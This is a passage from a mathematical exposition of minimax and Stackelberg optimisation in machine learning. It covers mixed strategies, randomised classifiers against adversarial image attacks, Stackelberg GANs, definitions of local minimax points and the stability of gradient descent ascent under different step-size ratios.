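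This argument works even if r is not convex in x or concave in y, which the corresponding theorem for Nash equilibria in single actions requires. However, it relies on a condition on the follower's options that is missing from the 2022 paper by Goktas and colleagues, which assumes continuous payoffs and constraints, compact sets, and at least one permitted reply. The game f = x + y with xy ≤ 0, treated as a Markov game with a single state, meets all of these assumptions. Value iteration, with an infimum in place of the minimum, correctly finds the value 0, but no policy of the leader achieves it. The 2024 paper by Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald adds the missing condition, requiring the follower's options to vary continuously with the leader's action.

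The 2022 paper applies the theory to Fisher markets in which buyers can save part of their budget for later rounds. The 2024 paper replaces value iteration with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts both policies using noisy gradient estimates from observed play. The method can handle continuous states and converges in polynomial time when the game is convex-concave in the sense that φ is convex. The paper's experiments use reach-avoid problems, in which one player tries to reach a target while avoiding the other player. Goktas and colleagues found that Stackelberg policies avoided danger and reached the target more reliably than Nash policies.

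## What moving first costs, and how randomising reduces it

The minimax gap, min-max minus max-min, is how much worse the leader does by moving first than by moving second and seeing the other player's move. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The follower wins 1 from the leader if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the leader announces either side, the follower shows the same side and the leader loses 1, so min-max is 1. If the follower had to announce first, the leader would show the opposite side and win 1, so max-min is −1. The gap is therefore 2, which is the whole range of the payoff, as with sin(x + y).

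Suppose the leader announces only a probability p of heads, and the follower has to choose before learning which side comes up. On average, choosing heads earns the follower p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and choosing tails earns 1 − 2p. The follower picks the larger of the two, so the leader's expected loss is |2p − 1|. This is zero at p = 1/2, so the leader can reveal the entire strategy and lose nothing on average, because the follower still doesn't know which side will come up.

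A mixed strategy, or mixture, is a probability distribution over actions. In the earlier game with three classifiers, a developer who had to release one of them chose B and faced 30 errors per 100 images. Suppose a server instead answers each request using A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. Blur then causes 10/4 + 3 × 30/4 = 25 errors on average, and noise causes 40/4 + 3 × 20/4 = 25. An attacker who moves first can randomise too. Choosing blur or noise with equal probability causes an average of 25 errors against A, 25 against B and 55 against C. Both orders of play now give 25 errors, compared with a min-max of 30 and a max-min of 20 without randomising.

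Linear programming finds the best mixtures for any finite table of this kind. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses it to choose from lists of known attacks and defences. The solution is optimal only against the attacks on the list.

### Glicksberg's theorem

Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so no table can list them. Jin and colleagues cite a theorem that Irving Glicksberg published in 1952, which covers this case. If f is continuous and X and Y are compact, then

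min over μ of max over ν of E f(x, y) = max over ν of min over μ of E f(x, y),

where μ and ν are probability distributions over X and Y, and E is the average when x is drawn from μ and y from ν. A Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies also exists. For sin(x + y), for example, a leader who draws x evenly between 0 and 2π has an expected loss of 0 against every y.

The theorem doesn't require f to be convex in x or concave in y, because the game over distributions is convex-concave whatever the shape of f. A mixture of two distributions is another distribution, so each player's set of distributions is convex. The expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, and a linear function is both convex and concave.

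The order of play then stops mattering. Let v be the common value of the two sides. A leader who uses the best mixture μ\* loses at most v on average, even if the follower knows μ\*. If the leader instead moved second, against the follower's best mixture, it still couldn't get its average loss below v. So neither player gains from seeing the other's distribution first.

The follower doesn't need to randomise, because an average of payoffs can't exceed the largest of them. The leader therefore still faces a Stackelberg problem, but now commits to a distribution.

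### Releasing a single model

The theorem applies only if the follower has to choose before the draw. If a developer trains a mixture, draws one network from it and publishes that network, the attacker chooses after the draw. In the classifier game, the attacker would see A a quarter of the time and cause 40 errors, and would see B the rest of the time and cause 30. That averages 32.5 errors, which is worse than always releasing B. In general, the expected loss from publishing a random draw is the average of φ(x), which can't be lower than the minimum of φ. To benefit from the mixture, the developer has to keep all the networks on a server and draw again for every request.

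Even this arrangement protects less against an attacker who can try repeatedly. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who knows the whole mixture and can query it without limit but can't predict which classifier will be drawn, and they measure the average error. They note that other researchers consider an attacker who gets N attempts and needs only one success. If an altered image fools the mixture half the time, ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

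Some applications also need to give the same answer every time they receive the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives critical decisions as an example. It proves that a classifier that adds random noise to its inputs can be made deterministic by fixing enough of the random draws in advance, and that the deterministic version will, with high probability, have a similar loss under attack.

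### How many models a mixture needs

The best mixture may spread over infinitely many settings of x, but a computer can store only a finite number. Jin and colleagues bound how many are enough. Suppose f is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving a distance r changes f by at most Lr, and suppose X and Y have diameter at most D. Let d₂ be the number of variables in y. Then there is a constant c such that, if

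N ≥ c · d₂ · (LD/ε)² · log(LD/ε),

some list x₁, …, x_N, with each entry played equally often, satisfies

max over y of [f(x₁, y) + … + f(x_N, y)]/N ≤ v + ε.

In the proof, the points xᵢ in the list are drawn independently at random from the best mixture μ\*. For one fixed y, the payoffs f(xᵢ, y) differ by at most LD. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent numbers, the probability that the list's average payoff exceeds its expected value by ε/2 or more is then at most exp(−Nε²/(4L²D²)).

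The list has to work against infinitely many y at once. The proof therefore uses a finite cover of Y, a set of points such that every y lies within ε/(2L) of one of them. The cover needs roughly (LD/ε)^d₂ points. Once N reaches the stated size, the failure probabilities over the cover sum to at most 1/2. Moving from any y to the nearest point of the cover changes the average payoff by at most ε/2, so the total error is at most ε. A random list therefore works with probability at least 1/2, so a suitable list exists.

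The formula depends on the number of variables the follower controls but not on the number in x, so larger networks don't by themselves require longer lists. An attack on one colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables, and with LD/ε = 10 the formula gives a length of about 700,000 times c. This is an upper bound, and a particular game may need a far shorter list.

Finding the list is an ordinary minimax problem in which the leader controls N copies of x. Jin and colleagues point out that solving the same problem with the roles reversed gives the follower's mixture, and that the two mixtures together are an approximate Nash equilibrium. This replaces one search over distributions with two Stackelberg problems, but both are large and must be solved globally.

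### Many generators against one discriminator

In *Stackelberg GAN*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2018) train several generators, each with its own weights, against one discriminator. The payoff is the average of the usual GAN payoffs over the generators. To make an image, the program picks one generator at random. The paper calls the discriminator the leader and the generators the followers, the reverse of the usual assignment. This doesn't affect the gap, which compares both orders of play. In the notation used here, the generators are still x₁, …, x_I and the discriminator y.

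Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the payoff is concave in the discriminator's parameters and some technical conditions hold, the gap is at most ε when the number of generators exceeds (t + 1)Δ/ε. Here t is the number of discriminator parameters, and Δ measures how far a single generator's part of the problem is from being convex. This bound is of order 1/ε, whereas an earlier one by Arora and colleagues, based on a covering argument, was of order 1/ε².

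The improvement comes from the Shapley-Folkman lemma, which makes precise the idea that a sum of many sets is nearly convex. For example, the average of two numbers from {0, 1} can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the average of ten can be any multiple of 1/10 from 0 to 1, so the gaps shrink as the number of terms grows. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The lemma states that, for sets in m dimensions, any point in the convex hull of their sum can be written as a sum of one point per set, where at most m of the points come from the convex hulls of their sets and the rest come from the sets themselves. The bound m does not depend on the number of sets.

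In the proof, each generator contributes a set in t + 1 dimensions, one for each discriminator parameter and one for the payoff. If all these sets were convex, the gap would be zero. By the lemma, we need to replace at most t + 1 of them with their convex hulls, and each replacement changes the summed payoff by at most Δ. Dividing by I, the number of generators, gives an error of at most (t + 1)Δ/I.

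Zhang and colleagues compared their method with other GANs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Their model scored 26.76, while MGAN, an earlier GAN with several generators and about as many parameters in total, scored 31.34. Shrunk to the size of DCGAN, a standard single-generator model, their model scored 29.88 and DCGAN scored 37.7. On handwritten digits, a single generator produced mostly 1s, while ten generators covered every digit, each producing one or two of them. In tests on artificial data, enlarging a single generator didn't give the same variety.

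The theorem doesn't explain these results. A deep discriminator's payoff is not concave in its parameters, so the bound has extra terms that adding generators doesn't remove. The required number of generators also grows with t, which is often in the millions, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments used 5, 10 or 20 generators and did best with 10. The experiments measured image quality and variety, not the gap, so the improvement may come from letting each generator specialise.

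### Randomised classifiers

A change to an image that fools one classifier may not fool another, so choosing between them at random could make attacks less reliable. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) consider two-class problems in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. They prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action, and that for any one classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better. To build a mixture, they take a classifier, find the best attack on it, and add a second classifier that does as well as possible on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, they reported that the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single network with standard adversarial training, but 80% rather than 83% accurate on unaltered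 images.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove that the gap also closes without the penalty if both sides randomise. Their theorem covers error counts, which are not continuous and so fall outside Glicksberg's theorem. They illustrate the benefit of randomising with images reduced to points on a line. Half the data is at 0 and labelled "minus", and the other half is split between −1 and 1 and labelled "plus". The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier assigns "plus" only to points left of −1/2, and the other only to points right of 1/2. Against either one alone, the attacker can cause an error on every point. If a coin flip decides between them, the attacker can move a point at 0 left or right, but either move causes an error in only one classifier. Moving the other points to 0 still makes both classifiers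 misclassify them, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4.

A classifier that always answers "minus" does better still. It is wrong only on the "plus" points, so its error rate is 1/2 whatever the attacker does. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as a given mixture. For each threshold α, they define a classifier that answers "plus" when the mixture's probability of answering "plus" is above α. A finite mixture's error rate under attack equals the average of these classifiers' error rates under attack as α runs from 0 to 1, so at least one of them is no worse than the mixture. In the example, thresholds below 1/2 give an error rate of 1 and the rest give 1/2, which averages to 3/4. The theorem is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues because it applies when the attacker faces no penalty.

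Mixing can still save computation, because the mixture runs only one network on each image, while the deterministic classifier amounts to a weighted vote and has to run them all. The theorem fails with more than two classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct datasets on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error under attack, and they identify three conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help.

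For mixtures of given classifiers, the 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues has an exact formula:

error of the mixture = average error of its members − average matching-penny gap.

All errors here are measured under attack. The matching-penny gap of an image is the share of the mixture's classifiers that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest share it can fool with a single change to the image. In the example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 at the point 0 and zero elsewhere. Its average is 1/4, so the formula gives the mixture an error of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap makes up for the higher errors of the weaker members. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. Under certain conditions, an even mixture of two classifiers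 can beat any single one. It works best when both are accurate but people have to alter their data differently to satisfy each one.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the early gains disappeared when they tested the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues with an attack designed for mixtures. For one network architecture on CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the earlier kind of attack but 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of the adversarially trained network alone. The mixture also did worse than the single network for the four other architectures and on three other image collections. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds of using each network, the best choice was to use the adversarially trained one every time. The earlier tests underestimated φ because the attacker, who is the follower in this game, was not giving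 a best response.

Meunier and colleagues had reported a smaller gain on CIFAR-10, just over one percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long. Their final test also used an adapted version of a standard attack, so the gain may not hold against a stronger one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, went on to derive conditions under which mixtures help and proposed a new training method, BARRE. They report that it defends effectively against strong attacks across several architectures and datasets, so their results are better evidence for randomising than the original experiments.

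## Equilibria that are only locally optimal

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, x\* must do at least as well as every other x when the follower can choose its reply from all of Y. A program that trains neural networks can't compare every x or search all of Y. It can compute f and its gradient at the current pair, which show only what small changes would do. In ordinary minimisation, people settle for a local minimum, a point that no small change improves. Because finding the global solution is NP-hard in general, Jin and colleagues asked what a local minimum should mean when a second player gets to reply.

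### Why local Nash equilibria ignore the order of play

Most earlier papers simply shrank the Nash definition. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local Nash equilibrium if, for some δ > 0,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*)

for every x within δ of x\* and every y within δ of y\*. As in the global definition, y stays at y\* while the leader tries other values of x. The definition is also the same whichever player goes first, so it can't reflect the order of play.

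Let f(x, y) = −3x² + 4xy − y² for real x and y. If y stayed at 0, the leader could lower the payoff from 0 to −3x² by moving from 0 to any nonzero x, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the follower's best response to x is y = 2x, so φ(x) = −3x² + 8x² − 4x² = x². The leader minimizes φ only at x = 0, so the origin is the game's only Stackelberg equilibrium.

The derivative test for local Nash equilibria leaves out the same information. The Hessian's blocks H_xx and H_yy hold the second derivatives in x alone and in y alone, while H_xy and its transpose H_yx hold the mixed ones. A stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if H_xx is positive definite, so that f curves upwards in every x direction, and H_yy is negative definite, so that f curves downwards in every y direction. The test does not use the mixed derivatives, which determine how the best response shifts when x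 changes.

### Letting the follower respond nearby

Jin and colleagues call (x\*, y\*) a local minimax point if there are a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y\* of f(x, y′)

for every δ up to δ₀, every x within δ of x\* and every y within δ of y\*. The left inequality makes y\* the best nearby reply to x\*. The right one means that after any small move by the leader, the follower has a reply near y\* that leaves the leader no better off.

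The follower needs its own radius because x and y may be different kinds of quantity, such as network weights and changes to pixels, so a distance in one has no fixed equivalent in the other. In the example, the reply y = kx gives a payoff of (−3 + 4k − k²)x², which is negative if k is below 1, so the follower has to move at least as far as the leader. If we measured y in units ten times smaller, the follower's distance would have to be at least ten times the leader's, although the game would be the same. Under a definition that fixed h(δ) = δ, the origin would qualify in the first units but not in the second.

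The condition h(δ) → 0 keeps the definition local. Without it, the follower could respond to a tiny change in x by moving to a distant part of Y, and whether a point qualified would depend on the values of f far from that point.

An equivalent form does without h. Let

g_ε(x) = max over y within ε of y\* of f(x, y),

which is the worst-case function against a follower who can't move further than ε. For continuous f, the pair is a local minimax point exactly when y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y) and x\* is a local minimum of g_ε for every small enough ε > 0.

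In the example, g_ε(x) = x² when |x| ≤ ε/2, because the follower can reach its best response 2x. For larger |x|, the follower moves the full distance ε towards 2x, and g_ε(x) = (3|x| − ε)(ε − |x|), which is positive for |x| < ε and negative for |x| > ε. So x = 0 minimises g_ε only over |x| ≤ ε, and this range shrinks to the point 0 as ε tends to 0.

*Understanding Minimax Optimization in Modern Machine Learning* (Zhang, 2021) proves that, if f is upper semicontinuous in y, a local minimax point is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when a single neighbourhood of x\* works for every small ε, instead of shrinking with ε. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, because the follower can always reply by staying at y\*. As with the global versions, a point is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a local solution for both orders of play.

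### The second-order test

If f is continuously differentiable and both players can move in every direction, a local minimax point must be stationary. The slope in y is zero because y\* is a local maximum. Suppose the slope in x were not zero, and the leader took a short step downhill to x. For any nearby reply y′, the change in the payoff is

f(x, y′) − f(x\*, y\*) = [f(x, y′) − f(x\*, y′)] + [f(x\*, y′) − f(x\*, y\*)].

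The second bracket is at most zero, because y\* is the best nearby reply to x\*. The first bracket is negative if the step is short enough, because the slope in x is almost the same at y′ as at y\*. The leader would then gain whatever nearby reply the follower chose, so the point would not be local minimax.

At a stationary point, a move of u by the leader and v by the follower changes the payoff by approximately

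½uᵀH_xx u + uᵀH_xy v + ½vᵀH_yy v,

where uᵀ is u written as a row. If H_yy is negative definite, this expression has a single maximum over v, where its derivative H_yx u + H_yy v is zero. The follower's best response is therefore v = −H_yy⁻¹H_yx u. Substituting it gives

½uᵀ(H_xx − H_xy H_yy⁻¹ H_yx)u.

The matrix in brackets is a Schur complement, and it gives the curvature of the leader's cost once the follower has responded. If a stationary point has a negative definite H_yy and a positive definite Schur complement, every small move by the leader raises its own cost, so the point is local minimax. Jin and colleagues call such a point a strict local minimax point.

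Because H_yy is negative definite, the term from the follower's response can only add upward curvature. A point that passes the Nash test therefore passes this one too, and a point can pass this test even when H_xx is negative.

For f = −3x² + 4xy − y², the second derivatives are H_xx = −6, H_xy = 4 and H_yy = −2. The Schur complement is −6 − 4 × (−1/2) × 4 = 2, which is also the second derivative of φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) = x². Since H_yy is negative and the Schur complement is positive, the origin passes the second-order test for a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

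For f = 3x² + 4xy + y², the second derivatives f_xx, f_xy and f_yy are 6, 4 and 2. Because f_yy is positive, y = 0 minimises f when x = 0, so it is the worst reply for a follower trying to maximise f. The origin is therefore not a local Stackelberg equilibrium, whatever the values of f_xx and f_xy. The simplest training method, gradient descent-ascent with equal step sizes for both players, still converges to it.

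At a local minimax point, H_yy can't have any upward curvature, and if it is negative definite, the Schur complement can't have any downward curvature. Either can still have zero curvature, which makes the test inconclusive. The earlier example sin(x + y) has no local Nash equilibria. Where x + y = π/2, all its second derivatives are −1, so the Schur complement is −1 + 1 = 0. These points are still local minimax, because the follower can answer any small change in x with the opposite change in y and keep the sine at 1.

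Zhang gives an exact criterion for stationary points (x\*, y\*) where H_yy is invertible. Near such a point, setting the gradient of f in y to zero determines a reply y(x) for each x. The point is local minimax if and only if H_yy is negative definite there and x\* is a local minimum of f(x, y(x)).

### Global solutions that are not local ones

In ordinary minimisation, every global minimum is also a local minimum. Jin and colleagues show that a Stackelberg equilibrium can be neither a local minimax point nor even stationary. Their example is

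f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x in [−1, 1] and y in [−2π, 2π].

At x = 0 the follower has two equally good replies, π and −π, and the payoff is 1. The reply near π is better when x is positive, and the one near −π is better when x is negative. The follower therefore gets at least 1 + 0.2π|x|, so φ is smallest at x = 0, and (0, π) and (0, −π) are both Stackelberg equilibria. But at (0, π) the slope of f in x is 0.2π, so a leader who moved slightly left would gain if the follower stayed near π. The leader would lose only because the follower can jump to the reply near −π.

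A local search that starts near (0, π) therefore pushes x to the left. It can end at x = −1 and y ≈ 2.94, a local minimax point on the edge of the rectangle of allowed pairs. The payoff there is about 0.39, which is much better for the leader than 1, but the follower's best response to x = −1 is y ≈ −3.34, which raises the payoff to about 1.65. Against an unrestricted follower, the leader would therefore be worse off at this local solution than at the global one.

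Requiring the gradient to be zero doesn't remove the problem. Zhang's example is f(x, y) = x³y. With y between −2 and 2, φ(x) = 2|x|³, so (0, 1) is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it is stationary too. But if y stays close to 1, the leader can lower the payoff by making x negative, so the point is not local minimax.

Some games have no local minimax points, even with a smooth f and compact sets. Jin and colleagues use the example f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, with both variables in [−1, 1]. For any x, this function curves upwards in y, so the follower's local maxima can lie only at y = 1 and y = −1. Near y = 1 the payoff falls as x rises, so the leader increases x until x = 1, where y = −1 is the only local maximum left. Near y = −1 the payoff falls as x decreases, so the leader then decreases x until x = −1, where only y = 1 is left. The Stackelberg equilibria are (0, 1) and (0, −1), but a leader who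 considers only nearby replies would leave either of them.

Jin and colleagues also give a condition under which a global solution is a local one. Suppose that for every x, each local maximum of f(x, y) over y is also a global maximum, and f is strongly concave in y around it. If x changes slightly, the local maximum at y\* shifts slightly. The shifted point is still a global maximum by assumption, so the follower's best nearby reply gives the leader a loss of φ(x), which is at least φ(x\*). This argument assumes that y\* is in the interior of Y. The condition fails in the cosine example because one of the two peaks is lower than the other whenever x is not 0.

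*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker condition. For each x near x\*, the distance from y\* to some best response must be at most a fixed multiple of the distance from x to x\*. There may be other, lower local maxima, as long as the follower never has to switch to a distant one. The condition holds if f has Lipschitz gradients and is strongly concave in y, and Y is convex. It may fail when an attacker or discriminator has several competing strategies.

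Some of these difficulties don't arise for quadratic functions, the usual test cases. If a quadratic f has no linear or constant terms, scaling x and y by the same factor multiplies f by the square of that factor. So if the origin is a local minimax point of such a function on the whole space, it is also a global one. Zhang warns that quadratics look like good local models of any smooth game but are special in many respects.

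### Rival definitions

Yurii Evtushenko proposed a local definition in 1974. A pair qualifies if it is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the game restricted to some neighbourhood of the pair. Every local minimax point qualifies, and so does every Stackelberg equilibrium, since the neighbourhood can be the whole domain. Such a pair therefore exists whenever f is continuous and the players' strategy sets are compact.

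But the definition isn't really local. In the cosine example, (0, −π) qualifies when y can be anything from −2π to 2π. If we remove the replies above 0, it no longer qualifies, even though f hasn't changed near the point. A solution in this sense need not be stationary, so a gradient method may not stop at one. The Schur-complement test also works for this definition, a result Zhang credits to Evtushenko.

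*Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2020) instead defines a local equilibrium using derivatives. At a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower's objective passes the usual second-order test for an optimum, and so does the leader's cost after the follower's response is substituted into it. In a zero-sum game, such an equilibrium is the same as a strict local minimax point. The definition also covers general-sum games, and a program can check it from derivatives at a single point.

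Fiez and colleagues prove that differential Stackelberg equilibria are generic in zero-sum games, meaning that for all functions f outside a negligible set, every local Stackelberg equilibrium is a differential one. They also prove that such an equilibrium persists under small smooth changes to f and moves only slightly. For local minimax points, genericity follows because H_yy and the whole Hessian are both invertible at the stationary points of a typical f. The determinant of the Hessian is the product of the determinants of H_yy and the Schur complement, so the Schur complement has no direction of zero curvature. The necessary conditions are then also sufficient.

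But the theorem does not always hold for local Stackelberg equilibria as Fiez and colleagues define them. Like Evtushenko, they put no limit on the size of the neighbourhoods, so (0, π) qualifies in the cosine example even though it isn't stationary. Such points are not rare, because a small change to f only shifts the value of x at which the two peaks are equally high. The theorem holds only if the neighbourhoods are small enough to exclude distant replies.

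Fiez and colleagues mention one exception. For f(x, y) = xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium and therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium, but it isn't a differential one because H_yy = 0. They remedy this by perturbing f slightly. For example, subtracting cy²/2 from f, with c > 0, makes H_yy equal to −c and the Schur complement equal to 1/c, so the origin becomes a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

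Although this exception is "negligible", it matters in practice because people often design objectives to be linear in y. In Ma and colleagues' example of fair classification, x is a network, ℓᵢ(x) is its loss on category i, and the follower chooses the weight yᵢ for each category. The payoff y₁ℓ₁(x) + … + y_mℓ_m(x) has H_yy = 0 everywhere, so no point can be a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

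Ma and colleagues' calm local minimax point includes many of these cases. It is a local minimax point for which h(δ) can be chosen to be at most κδ, for some constant κ. The follower may still need to move further than the leader, but at most κ times as far.

*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) illustrates this with f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy. At the origin, H_yy is 0, so the Schur complement does not exist. The origin isn't a local Nash equilibrium either, because the leader can lower the payoff by changing x while y stays at 0. But the follower can answer x with y = x/2, which brings the payoff back to 0, so the origin is a calm local minimax point with κ = 1/2.

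The bound on the ratio excludes some genuine solutions. Ma and colleagues' example is

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ = −(x − y³)².

The follower can always reach 0, the highest possible payoff, by choosing the cube root of x, so the origin is both a global and a local minimax point. But when x is 0.001 the reply is 0.1, a hundred times as large, and when x is 0.000001 it is 0.01, ten thousand times as large. This ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no constant κ is large enough.

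| f | Point | Local Nash | Differential Stackelberg | Calm local minimax | Local minimax | Evtushenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3x² + 4xy − y² | (0, 0) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xy | (0, 0) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| −x² + 2xy | (0, 0) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ | (0, 0) | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.2xy − cos y | (0, π) | no | no | no | no | yes |

The bound makes second derivatives informative even when H_yy is not invertible. If v is at most κ times as large as u, every term beyond the second order is negligible for small u. Without the bound, a higher power of y can be as large as x², as y⁶ is in the example with the cube root. Ma and colleagues prove that at a calm local minimax point of a smooth, unconstrained game, every move u has some reply v that makes the second-order change in f nonnegative. For −x² + 2xy, the change is −u² + 2uv,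 and v = u makes it positive. For −(x − y³)², the change is −u² for every v, which confirms that the origin is not a calm local minimax point of that function. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (Ma and Ye, 2025) extends the concept and its optimality conditions to games in which the leader's choice restricts the follower's.

The gain is mainly in ruling points out. For smooth, unconstrained games, the sufficient condition of Ma and colleagues still requires H_yy to be negative definite, so it can't confirm that the origin is a local minimax point of −x² + 2xy. No test based only on the gradient and the Hessian could confirm this, because −x² + 2xy + y³ has the same first and second derivatives at the origin, but the origin is not a local minimax point of that function. The follower would gain by raising y from 0 while x stays at 0. Hu and Simchi-Levi stress that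 methods with guarantees based on second-order conditions can therefore converge to points that are not solutions. Their method also compares values of f at nearby replies, and from a close enough start it converges to any calm local minimax point with an invertible Hessian, including points where H_yy is singular.

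## Gradient descent ascent and the ratio of step sizes

Gradient descent ascent (GDA) is the simplest algorithm for finding a local minimax point. At each step x moves down the gradient of f and y moves up it:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η ∇ₓf(x_t, y_t)

y_{t+1} = y_t + τη ∇ᵧf(x_t, y_t)

The leader's step size is η and the follower's is τη, so τ is the timescale ratio. With τ = 1, the two players follow the same rule, and the algorithm has no first or second mover. With a large τ, y can change a lot while x hardly changes. Jin and colleagues note that, for small η, this is essentially the same as taking τ steps of ascent for every step of descent.

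The earlier example f = −3x² + 4xy − y² shows why a fast follower helps. The slope of f in x is −6x + 4y. If y stays at 0, the slope is −6x, and descent moves x away from the solution at 0. If y keeps up with the best response 2x, the slope is 2x, which is also the slope of the worst-case function φ(x) = x², so the leader's ordinary gradient steps descend φ and take x to 0.

In the extreme case, the program finds a reply within ε of the best one before every step of x. Jin and colleagues prove that this method approaches stationary points of φ if f is smooth and has a bounded gradient. Over T steps, the average squared gradient norm of a smoothed version of φ falls in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to ε. But each step of x requires solving a maximisation problem, so it matters whether a moderate τ is enough.

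### Stable points and rotation

As η shrinks to zero, GDA becomes a continuous motion with dx/dt = −∇ₓf and dy/dt = τ∇ᵧf. Close to a stationary point, a small deviation from the point changes at a rate given by the deviation multiplied by the Jacobian matrix

J = [ −H_xx  −H_xy ; τH_yx  τH_yy ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. An eigenvalue of J is a number λ for which some deviation changes at exactly λ times itself, and so grows or shrinks like e^{λt}. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small deviations die out and the point is stable. If some eigenvalue has a positive real part, the point is unstable. Jin and colleagues cite a theorem of Daskalakis and Panageas that GDA with small steps and a random start almost never converges to an unstable point.

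In ordinary gradient descent, the corresponding matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. In GDA, one player descends and the other ascends, so the mixed terms have opposite signs and the eigenvalues can be complex. The imaginary part makes x and y rotate around the point. For f = xy, the eigenvalues are ±i√τ, so in continuous time (x, y) orbits the origin forever at any τ. Discrete steps spiral outward because each one follows the tangent and lands outside the orbit. With equal step sizes η, the distance from the origin grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step.

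Rotation also limits the step size η at stable points. One step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ηλ, so the deviation shrinks only if η is below 2|Re λ|/|λ|². In *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019) attribute the very small step sizes that GDA often needs to eigenvalues with large imaginary parts.

### Two quadratics with the same threshold

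When each player controls one number, J has two rows and two columns. Both eigenvalues then have negative real parts exactly when the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant is positive. These are

trace = τH_yy − H_xx,  determinant = τ(H_xy² − H_xx H_yy).

For f = −3x² + 4xy − y², the trace is 6 − 2τ and the determinant is 4τ, so the origin, the true solution, is stable exactly when τ exceeds 3. For f = 3x² + 4xy + y², the trace is 2τ − 6 and the determinant is 4τ. The origin is no longer a local minimax point, but it is stable exactly when τ is below 3. Wang and colleagues use both functions to show that GDA with equal steps can miss a solution and can converge to a point that isn't one.

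| τ | Eigenvalues for −3x² + 4xy − y² | True solution | Eigenvalues for 3x² + 4xy + y² | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | unstable | −2, −2 | stable |
| 3 | ±3.46i | circling | ±3.46i | circling |
| 4 | −1 ± 3.87i | stable, with rotation | 1 ± 3.87i | unstable |
| 9 | −6, −6 | stable | 6, 6 | unstable |

The thresholds agree because the second function is minus the first with the sign of y reversed, so continuous-time GDA on one follows the paths of the other backwards.

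The two formulas also give the stability threshold for τ at any strict local minimax point when each player has one variable. The determinant is positive at every such point, so stability depends only on the trace. If H_xx is negative, the point is stable when τ exceeds H_xx/H_yy, which is −6/−2 = 3 in the example. If H_xx is positive, the point is a local Nash equilibrium and is stable at every τ. Jin and colleagues prove that strict local Nash equilibria are also stable at every τ in higher dimensions.

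When τ is far above the threshold, the leader's step size η must be small. In the first example, η must be below 1/8 when τ = 4 and below 1/3 when τ = 9, where the rotation has disappeared. When τ = 100, η must be below about 1/96, because otherwise the follower's step, which is a hundred times longer, overshoots.

### Thresholds for other games

Jin and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues split into two groups as τ tends to infinity. The slow ones approach the negatives of the Schur complement's eigenvalues, and the fast ones are approximately τ times the eigenvalues of H_yy. All of them have negative real parts if the Schur complement is positive definite and H_yy is negative definite, which is the second-order test for a strict local minimax point. Every strict local minimax point is therefore stable for large enough τ. Any other point that stays stable as τ grows must be degenerate,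 meaning H_yy is singular.

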